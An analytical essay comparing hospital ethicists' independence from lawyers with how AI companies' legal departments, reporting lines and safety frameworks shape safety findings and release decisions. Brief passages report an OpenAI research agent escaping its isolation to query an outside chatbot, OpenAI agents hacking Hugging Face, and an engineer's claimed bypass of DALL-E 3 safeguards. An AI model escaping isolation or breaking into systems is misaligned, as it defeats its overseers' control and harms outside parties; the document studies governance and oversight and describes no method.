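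Keeping ethics records separate from legal ones matters because of legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court and public view. Patients can normally obtain their medical records, including an ethicist's notes. If the ethicist worked for the legal department, the hospital might claim privilege for her advice, and the family might never learn that she had disagreed with the doctors. Ann Heesters, who directs ethics at a Toronto hospital network, told Kusterbeck that a note setting out the ethicist's reasons also helps to answer accusations that her advice is arbitrary. Yet 14 per cent of the hospitals in the survey by Fox and colleagues never recorded consultations in the patient's record.

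Many services also refer misconduct to other departments. Heesters said that unlawful, abusive or fraudulent behaviour is a matter for the legal department, medical affairs or human resources. This lets ethicists assure doctors that a consultation is not an investigation. But it also sends the most serious complaints to departments that protect the hospital, so the ethicist should at least be able to ask what happened to those complaints.

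### Who pays, and how good the services are

According to Danis and colleagues, 71 per cent of hospitals paid nobody specifically for ethics work. Where hospitals did, the money came from the hospital itself in 73 per cent of cases, from its parent health system in 23 per cent and from a university in fewer than 1 per cent. Danis and colleagues had to discard some implausible answers about pay.

Wasserman, Brummett and Navin (2023), in *It’s Worth What You Can Sell It for*, surveyed 133 American ethics consultants, of whom 24 per cent did the work unpaid. The sample came largely from a professional email list and probably over-represents academic hospitals. Many unpaid consultants are doctors whose main salary may come from the same hospital, so they are not necessarily independent of it. The accreditation rule does little to help them, because a hospital can meet it with a committee of volunteers.

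Hospitals may also have a financial interest in the advice. Wasserman and colleagues cite studies in which patients who had an ethics consultation spent fewer days in hospital, with no difference in overall deaths. One study estimated that a 485-bed hospital would save about $157,000 a year. The evidence is old and hard to interpret, but it suggests that separating ethicists from the lawyers is not enough to keep their advice independent. In the ventilator case, a hospital that fears a lawsuit has a reason to continue treatment, but the cost of intensive care may give it a reason to stop.

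By professional standards, access to the services is excellent but training is poor. Only 8 per cent of the people doing consultations had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. The share of hospitals that formally evaluated their service fell from 28 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent in the later survey.

Hospital ethics services vary widely in experience. The median service handled three cases a year, but the median in hospitals with at least 500 beds was 32. A large hospital can give its ethicists their own office and reporting line. In a small hospital where a few volunteers meet three times a year, an administrator may have to sit on the committee because nobody else is available.

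### What separation can cost

Schupmann examined three ways ethicists try to gain authority: acquiring professional expertise, securing administrative authority and building trust. Ethicists met obstacles to all three. Some received hundreds of requests a year, and doctors, administrators and attorneys deferred to them. Others received very few and struggled to get anyone to follow their advice. At some hospitals, doctors tended to follow risk managers or the patient's surrogate instead.

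An ethicist at such a hospital may be fully independent of the legal department yet have no effect on what happens to the patient. But where attorneys brought ethicists into cases, the two worked with clinicians towards a solution that everyone could accept. This is the best evidence in the interviews that separation can reduce an ethicist's influence. It comes from the ethicists' own accounts, however, and 31 interviews cannot show how common either pattern is. A solution acceptable to the lawyers may also be weaker than what the ethicist would have recommended alone.

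Ethicists also depended on the goodwill of doctors. One department chair told clinicians never to call the ethics service, and a nurse feared for her job after reporting that a patient had not given properly informed consent. One ethicist considered taking a concern to the chief medical officer, but worried that the doctor involved would never call again. Separating the ethics service from the legal department would not have solved these problems.

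Closeness to the lawyers can also make ethics committees seem less helpful to clinicians. Kusterbeck describes a study in which researchers interviewed 113 clinicians at three academic medical centres. Some found ethics committees unhelpful, partly because they thought the committees cared mostly about protecting the hospital from liability. Many ethicists therefore insist that they are not the "ethics police". *We are the Ethics Police* argues that they should stop saying this if it means withholding moral recommendations, since patients would suffer.

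Ethicists also get some of their influence from the law. Annas and Grodin report that some doctors find a committee's advice very hard to reject, because a patient who did badly afterwards might sue. Complete separation is therefore unrealistic. Hospitals would do better to let lawyers attend meetings, answer questions and refer cases, but give them no power to change a recommendation or keep it out of the patient's record.

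### When ethicists are sued

An ethicist who wants to keep her distance from the legal department may still need it to defend her if she is sued. In another article, Kusterbeck reports that lawsuits rarely name ethicists, largely because doctors and families are free to reject their advice. Edward Grant, an attorney who teaches at Georgetown University's bioethics centre, knew of no history of courts holding ethicists liable. But plaintiffs often begin by naming everyone involved, and even a successful defence takes time and money.

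Kristin Pierson, a defence attorney, represented a hospital ethics team in one such case. The team had recommended ending life support for a pregnant 18-year-old. Doctors presumed she was brain dead but could not do the confirming test because of the pregnancy. The plaintiffs alleged professional negligence, and the committee's chair had to explain the recommendation in pretrial questioning. The hospital and its clinicians won on the underlying malpractice claims, so the court did not have to decide whether the ethics advice had been negligent.

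Professional standards can help an ethicist resist pressure from her employer, but they may also increase this exposure. Grant and his co-authors point out that a plaintiff could use the field's published standards to argue that an ethicist had fallen short of them.

Pierson advises ethicists to write notes as events happen, communicate often with families and offer alternatives instead of insisting on one approach. Most of this is good practice anyway. The advice to offer alternatives is more troubling, because an ethicist who believes only one course is right might add others to protect herself.

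An employed ethicist will probably rely on the hospital for insurance and a lawyer, but her interests can conflict with the hospital's. If her note said the doctors should have removed the ventilator a week earlier, it might help her defence and damage the doctors'. Knowing this, she might consult the hospital's lawyers before writing the note, which would give them influence over her advice without any formal authority.

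An early proposal would have given each hospital ethics committee at least three lawyers: one for the hospital, one for the committee and one to give neutral advice. Annas and Grodin recall with relief that it failed. Three lawyers would probably have dominated the discussion. But the proposal was right that ethicists need their own lawyer, and a hospital could provide one through the ethicists' insurance without giving any lawyer a seat on the committee.

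## Legal departments and reporting lines in AI companies

Hospital lawyers mostly deal with ethicists about a single patient, but an AI company's legal department can affect a safety finding at almost every stage. Its lawyers may read a paper before publication, put a study under legal privilege, advise researchers on what to write down, and handle the complaint if a researcher objects. These powers have proper uses. A paper may reveal users' personal data, and an engineer who calls a product "illegal" in an email may be wrong about the law and still cause the company to lose a lawsuit. But lawyers can also use these powers to weaken a finding, and outsiders usually learn of it only through a leak or a trial. The best-known cases come from Google, Microsoft and Meta.

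### Google's review of research papers

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She and several others, including Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from huge collections of text. In November, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's staff. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but she says it fired her.

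Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored recent work on reducing these problems and that its authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks. Members of Gebru's team answered that Google often approved papers at short notice. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the objections were scholarly or commercial. Because Google employees blocked a paper that criticised a technology important to Google's business, even a fair review would have looked suspect.

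The lawyers' role is clearer in another dispute. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had begun requiring researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before working on sensitive topics, such as software that analyses faces. Two months later, Reuters described an internal email in which Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained about lawyers' changes to his team's paper on how language models can reveal private text from their training data. He said the lawyers had made the team change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and delete references to Google's own technology. Google denied trying to control the tone and said the paper had used some legal terms inaccurately.

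Google's answer probably explains some of the edits. Carlini reported that the lawyers had also removed "breach", a word with a legal meaning that a computer scientist might get wrong. But "dangers" has no such meaning, and the scientist should judge whether a leak of private text is dangerous.

People other than lawyers can also hold up research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made its review of papers stricter and could delay commercially important ones for six months. A person close to the company denied that DeepMind blocked papers about security flaws. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and later founded AVERI, said he left partly because of growing limits on what he could publish (Fortune, 2024). He accepted that a company needs some limits and had helped write OpenAI's, so his complaint is more credible than one from someone who opposed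 any review.

### Legal privilege and what researchers write down

In American law, attorney-client privilege protects communications made to get legal advice, but not the facts in them. If a researcher finds that a model helped a tester plan an attack, she must say so if asked in court, even if she told the company's lawyers first. But a study commissioned by lawyers may stay secret for years while the two sides argue about whether it was done to get legal advice, and nobody will ask the researcher about a finding they have never heard of. The privilege belongs to the company, not the researcher, so she cannot waive it even if she thinks the public should know.

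In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had interfered with research on children who used Meta's virtual reality headsets. The Washington Post had seen documents that they and other staff gave to Congress. Some dated from late 2021, soon after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked Meta's research on Instagram and teenagers. The documents suggested two ways to make sensitive research less risky for the company. Researchers could do the work under legal privilege, or describe their findings more cautiously and avoid terms such as "illegal".

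Sattizahn also described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenage boy said that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. According to Sattizahn, a superior ordered the team to delete the recording and the notes. Meta replied that any deletion would have been to comply with privacy laws on children's data, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, since the start of 2022. Privacy law might well require a company to delete a child's words, but it would hardly prevent researchers from reporting, without names, that a family had described such an incident.

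Meta's claim of privilege failed in at least one court. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams in Washington, D.C., ordered the company to hand over some communications with its lawyers in a case about harm to teenagers. Privilege does not cover legal advice that a client uses to commit or conceal a crime or fraud, and she found enough evidence that this exception applied, including advice to researchers to block or limit their findings. Meta called the exchanges routine legal advice and said nobody had destroyed any research.

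A month later, a court filing by American school districts suing Meta and other companies described a 2020 study called Project Mercury. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the work, and an employee compared keeping quiet about it to the conduct of tobacco companies. Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed. This is a reasonable scientific objection, because people who agree to give up Facebook may expect to feel better. But neither side is a good judge of how much the study proved, since the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the passages in the filing and Meta chose which studies to continue.

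Lawyers may also advise staff to write less. In the US government's search monopoly case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had trained staff to copy lawyers into sensitive emails, and many internal chats were automatically deleted after a day. That case was about competition, but a safety team with the same habits would have trouble showing later that it had warned anyone.

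These cases give AI developers a bad incentive to avoid studying dangers, because the studies produce documents that plaintiffs can use. Lawyers who think only about the next lawsuit may therefore advise against such studies. Laws that require risk assessments, such as California's, partly correct this incentive because a company that skips the assessment breaks the law.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's lawyers

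Shane Jones was a software engineering manager at Microsoft, and testing image generators was not part of his job. In December 2023 he found what he thought was a way around the safeguards on DALL-E 3, an OpenAI system that Microsoft used in its own products. He reported it to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the system. By his account, Microsoft's legal department contacted his manager and demanded that Jones delete the letter immediately. He deleted it, and said he asked the department for its reasons but never received them.

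Jones wrote to members of Congress in January 2024. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board, with examples of violent and sexual images that Microsoft's tool had produced from harmless requests. He asked the directors for an independent review that would include the legal department's decisions.

Microsoft and OpenAI said the technique Jones first reported did not get past their safety filters. Microsoft also said it had recommended its internal reporting channels to him and arranged meetings with product managers and its Office of Responsible AI. After CNBC reported the March letters, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. Jones may have been right that the product had problems, even if he was wrong about the original flaw. Microsoft's lawyers had a legitimate interest in keeping an unfixed weakness from the public, but an engineer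 ordered to stay silent without explanation has little reason to trust the next internal channel.

### How much authority ethics staff have

The best study of this is *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* by Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), who interviewed about 25 people working on AI ethics in technology companies. They call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because most had to persuade product teams one at a time and could seldom give orders. The interviewees described three main obstacles. Product launches took priority, ethical improvements were hard to express in the metrics companies used to judge staff, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on. Objecting to a launch was therefore a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

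An earlier study, *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* by Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), found similar problems in interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Many companies dealt with ethical questions only after outside pressure, and few rewarded staff for preventing harm. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), who surveyed and interviewed software engineers for *It's about Power*, found that fear of losing an income or a visa could stop people from raising concerns. People who volunteer for such interviews may be more frustrated than their colleagues. Still, hospital ethicists described to Schupmann a similar dependence on the goodwill of doctors.

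Safety researchers at frontier companies have more standing within their companies today than these ethics workers had, because a dangerous model is now a commercial and legal problem. But the companies have continued to reorganise.

| Date | Team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft, ethics and society | Microsoft laid off the last members and kept a central Office of Responsible AI |
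| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Most members moved to work on generative AI |
| January 2024 | Google, Responsible Innovation | Google split the team, and part of it joined the trust and safety staff |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Members moved to other groups |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Members moved to other groups after Brundage resigned |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Members moved to other groups, and the leader became "chief futurist" |
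| July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it, which OpenAI denies |

The Microsoft case shows that a company can lose the staff who apply its ethical principles to products when it merges teams. Platformer reported that the ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in 2022. Microsoft's central office wrote the principles, and this team had worked out with designers how to apply them to a product. An executive told the team that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft said it had added responsible AI staff in its product teams.

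*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI closed its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed the team weeks after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and had given subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that the team still existed and that its research leaders all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides agree that different people in existing teams now handle the different risks. This may put specialists closer to the engineers, but it makes Jain the main person who can see all the risks together, and much depends on her authority.

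That authority has varied. Aleksander Mądry led the Preparedness team until OpenAI reassigned him in July 2024. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an anonymous former employee said Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role there "who was empowered at all". One unnamed source is weak evidence about a whole company, but outsiders evidently can learn little from a title about whether executives listen.

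### OpenAI's route to a decision

The governance section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, describes how the company reviews a new model. Staff write a report on the model's dangerous capabilities and, if the model crosses a threshold, another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. He can also decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster", or hold up a decision.

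Company leaders appoint the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and the leaders may reappoint them. Lemmens criticised commercial review boards for giving their members no fixed term. A one-year term is only a small improvement, because a member who blocks a launch may be gone within a year.

OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. The committee gained stronger powers in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for OpenAI's corporate restructuring. It can now require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. OpenAI cannot quietly remove this power, because it made the commitment to public officials. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the committee, declined to tell the Associated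 Press whether it had ever stopped or changed a release.

Formal power over a chief executive may fail in a serious conflict. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. A committee that stopped an important model today might face similar pressure from staff whose shares depended on that model for their value.

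OpenAI has since extended its reviews to training. On 28 September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe, like those nuclear operators write. OpenAI wants one before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

The guidelines include an unusual protection for dissent. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, makes a separate estimate of the risk and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the training run. The Safety and Security Committee can see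 the documents. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically.

This is the strongest internal arrangement that OpenAI has described. Finding faults is much less risky for people when it is their job, which addresses the personal risk that Ali and colleagues described. The automatic pause is also valuable because it works without anyone having to be brave. The vetoes are less secure because their holders are company executives, probably with large shareholdings, and because OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

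OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. The model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that the Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and that the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Because the group's check is optional, some decisions are left to the people running the project.

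The authority to stop work matters as much as the means to do so, as an incident at OpenAI shows. On 20 September, a research agent found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before staff stopped the job. OpenAI can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to give that order unless an automatic rule applies.

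### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version in force in 2025, the officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the report on the model's capabilities, and the comments from staff and outsiders. Critical comments would therefore reach people who could ask about them. Jared Kaplan, who took the role in October 2024, is a co-founder, which makes him hard to ignore but also gives him a very large interest in the company's success.

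Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. The new one keeps the officer and relies more on regular risk reports, such as the one METR criticised in May. The Future of Life Institute urged the company to restore its earlier promises to pause.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Those directors can dismiss the chief executive, but the trustees do not make decisions about models. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust is much better suited to replacing reckless leaders over several years than to stopping a single launch.

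Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a safety case for a dangerous model goes to "appropriate" governance bodies. Earlier versions named the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google as examples. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which of these bodies could halt a release over executives' objections, and recommended appointing an executive risk officer. DeepMind had negotiated with Google for years over a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

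| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Safety staff and outside reviewers | Safety staff and internal councils |
| Who decides on release | The chief executive or his designee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | An "appropriate" governance body |
| Who can overrule them | The board, and its safety committee can halt a release | The board | Unclear for the councils, though Google's leadership controls the company |
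| Record of disagreement | The advisory group's reasoning, and dissenting reports on training | Internal comments that went to the board, under the 2025 policy | No published rule to record an overruling |

OpenAI documents the advisory group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. These are useful records, but OpenAI does not promise in either framework to tell the public when its leaders reject the group's advice. Even a yearly count of such cases, without details, would help outsiders judge whether the group has any influence.

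The problem extends beyond these three developers. METR compared the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies included some form of accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. A company that sets no such conditions can overrule its safety staff without breaking its own rules.

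### A line to the board that bypasses counsel

A head of safety who disagrees with the chief executive may have to go through that same executive or the general counsel to reach the board. A better rule would let her meet regularly with the board's safety committee without either of them present, and would require the committee's consent to dismiss her. American banking has a partial model in the Federal Reserve rules that require the chief risk officer of a large bank to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The rule works only if somebody holds the job, and Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of the year before it failed.

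The committee would also need its own lawyer. Otherwise it would probably ask the general counsel what to do about the warning, which would involve the legal department again. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already lets the audit committees of listed companies hire independent counsel at the company's expense. OpenAI and Anthropic could give the same right to whoever hears safety warnings.

The most serious objection is that a team that answers to the board may know too little about the product as it develops. Engineers might stop inviting its members to early meetings, just as some doctors avoid the ethics service. The team would then hear about a design only when it was hard to change. Microsoft's experience supports this, because the team it closed was the one that worked directly with designers.

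But a company need not move the whole team. Most safety researchers could stay in the groups that build models, and only the head of safety would report to the board. The head of safety would have the final word on the researchers' promotion and pay, so they could stay close to the work and a manager whose launch they might delay would not control their careers. Some friction would remain, since they would have two bosses and the product manager would see them every day.

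### An opinion that lawyers may annotate but not edit

Under this rule, the safety team would write its opinion on a model, sign it and send it to the person who decides. Lawyers could add comments in the margin but could not change the text. In Carlini's case, the word "dangers" would have stayed. A lawyer could have noted that "breach" was inaccurate, and Carlini could have corrected it or left it for the reader to judge. If the company published the opinion, it could remove trade secrets and instructions useful to attackers, but would have to mark each gap.

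The rule would also make privilege easier to handle. A safety opinion written to help an executive decide on a launch is not legal advice, and the company should not present it as such. The lawyers' comments often would be legal advice, and could go in a separate document that stayed private. A court could then read the safety opinion without seeing the company's legal strategy.

Companies have good reason to involve lawyers, because published safety statements now carry legal liability under SB 53 and, for Anthropic, under securities law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that new laws increasingly use developers' safety frameworks to hold companies to account. This liability is a reason for lawyers to read and challenge an opinion, but they can do both without rewriting it.

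Liability can also strengthen a safety team. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control over its models. Forlini (2026) covered the accusation in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The accusation is not a finding by a court or regulator, but a researcher inside a company can use the threat of such a complaint. An executive who would dismiss her worry as excessive caution may listen when the general counsel tells him that skipping a test could break the law.

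How much this helps depends on who writes the binding promises. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework, which can go beyond what the law requires. The legal department decides which updates the Frontier Governance Framework needs and oversees them. That framework is the one that counts under SB 53. This arrangement is understandable because lawyers know what the statute requires, but it could lead OpenAI to keep its firmest promises in the Preparedness Framework, which the law does not enforce. Material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework go to the board's safety committee, which could ask the Safety Advisory Group for a written view on each one.

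Both documents may change again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came near the threshold for critical cyber capability. The rewrite would be a good time to adopt a rule against editing.

The main weakness of such a rule is that people can avoid it by not writing things down. If plaintiffs could obtain every safety opinion, managers might ask for the important parts in conversation instead. A company could prevent this by requiring a signed opinion before release. The author might still soften her words because she knew who would read them, and no rule about lawyers' edits would prevent that.

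### A separate complaints office

OpenAI's compliance team has replaced its lawyers in coordinating staff complaints, but it is still one of the departments that protect the company. AIWI notes that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming legal privilege over discussions of a complaint and its investigation. If it did, an employee who sued for retaliation might be unable to see how the company had discussed her. AIWI also quotes the National Whistleblower Center's warning that company lawyers who receive complaints must act in the company's interest.

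A separate office would receive complaints, report to the board's safety committee and have its own budget and lawyer. It would promise not to claim legal privilege over the facts it found. It would also need technical staff, or quick access to them, because an investigator who can't tell a serious failure from a faulty test will rely on the managers named in the complaint.

Such an office would have given Shane Jones someone to ask for reasons when the lawyers told him to delete his letter. It would have been even more useful in the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. Before the dismissals, it could have examined the evidence that they had mishandled confidential information. OpenAI's lawyers could still have argued for dismissal, but they would have had to convince someone who did not work for them.

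OpenAI already separates the decision to publish an account of a safety incident from its lawyers. Any employee can propose publication, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The group is not independent, because the company's leaders appoint its members. But its job is to assess danger, so it is less likely than a legal department to treat publication mainly as a source of lawsuits.
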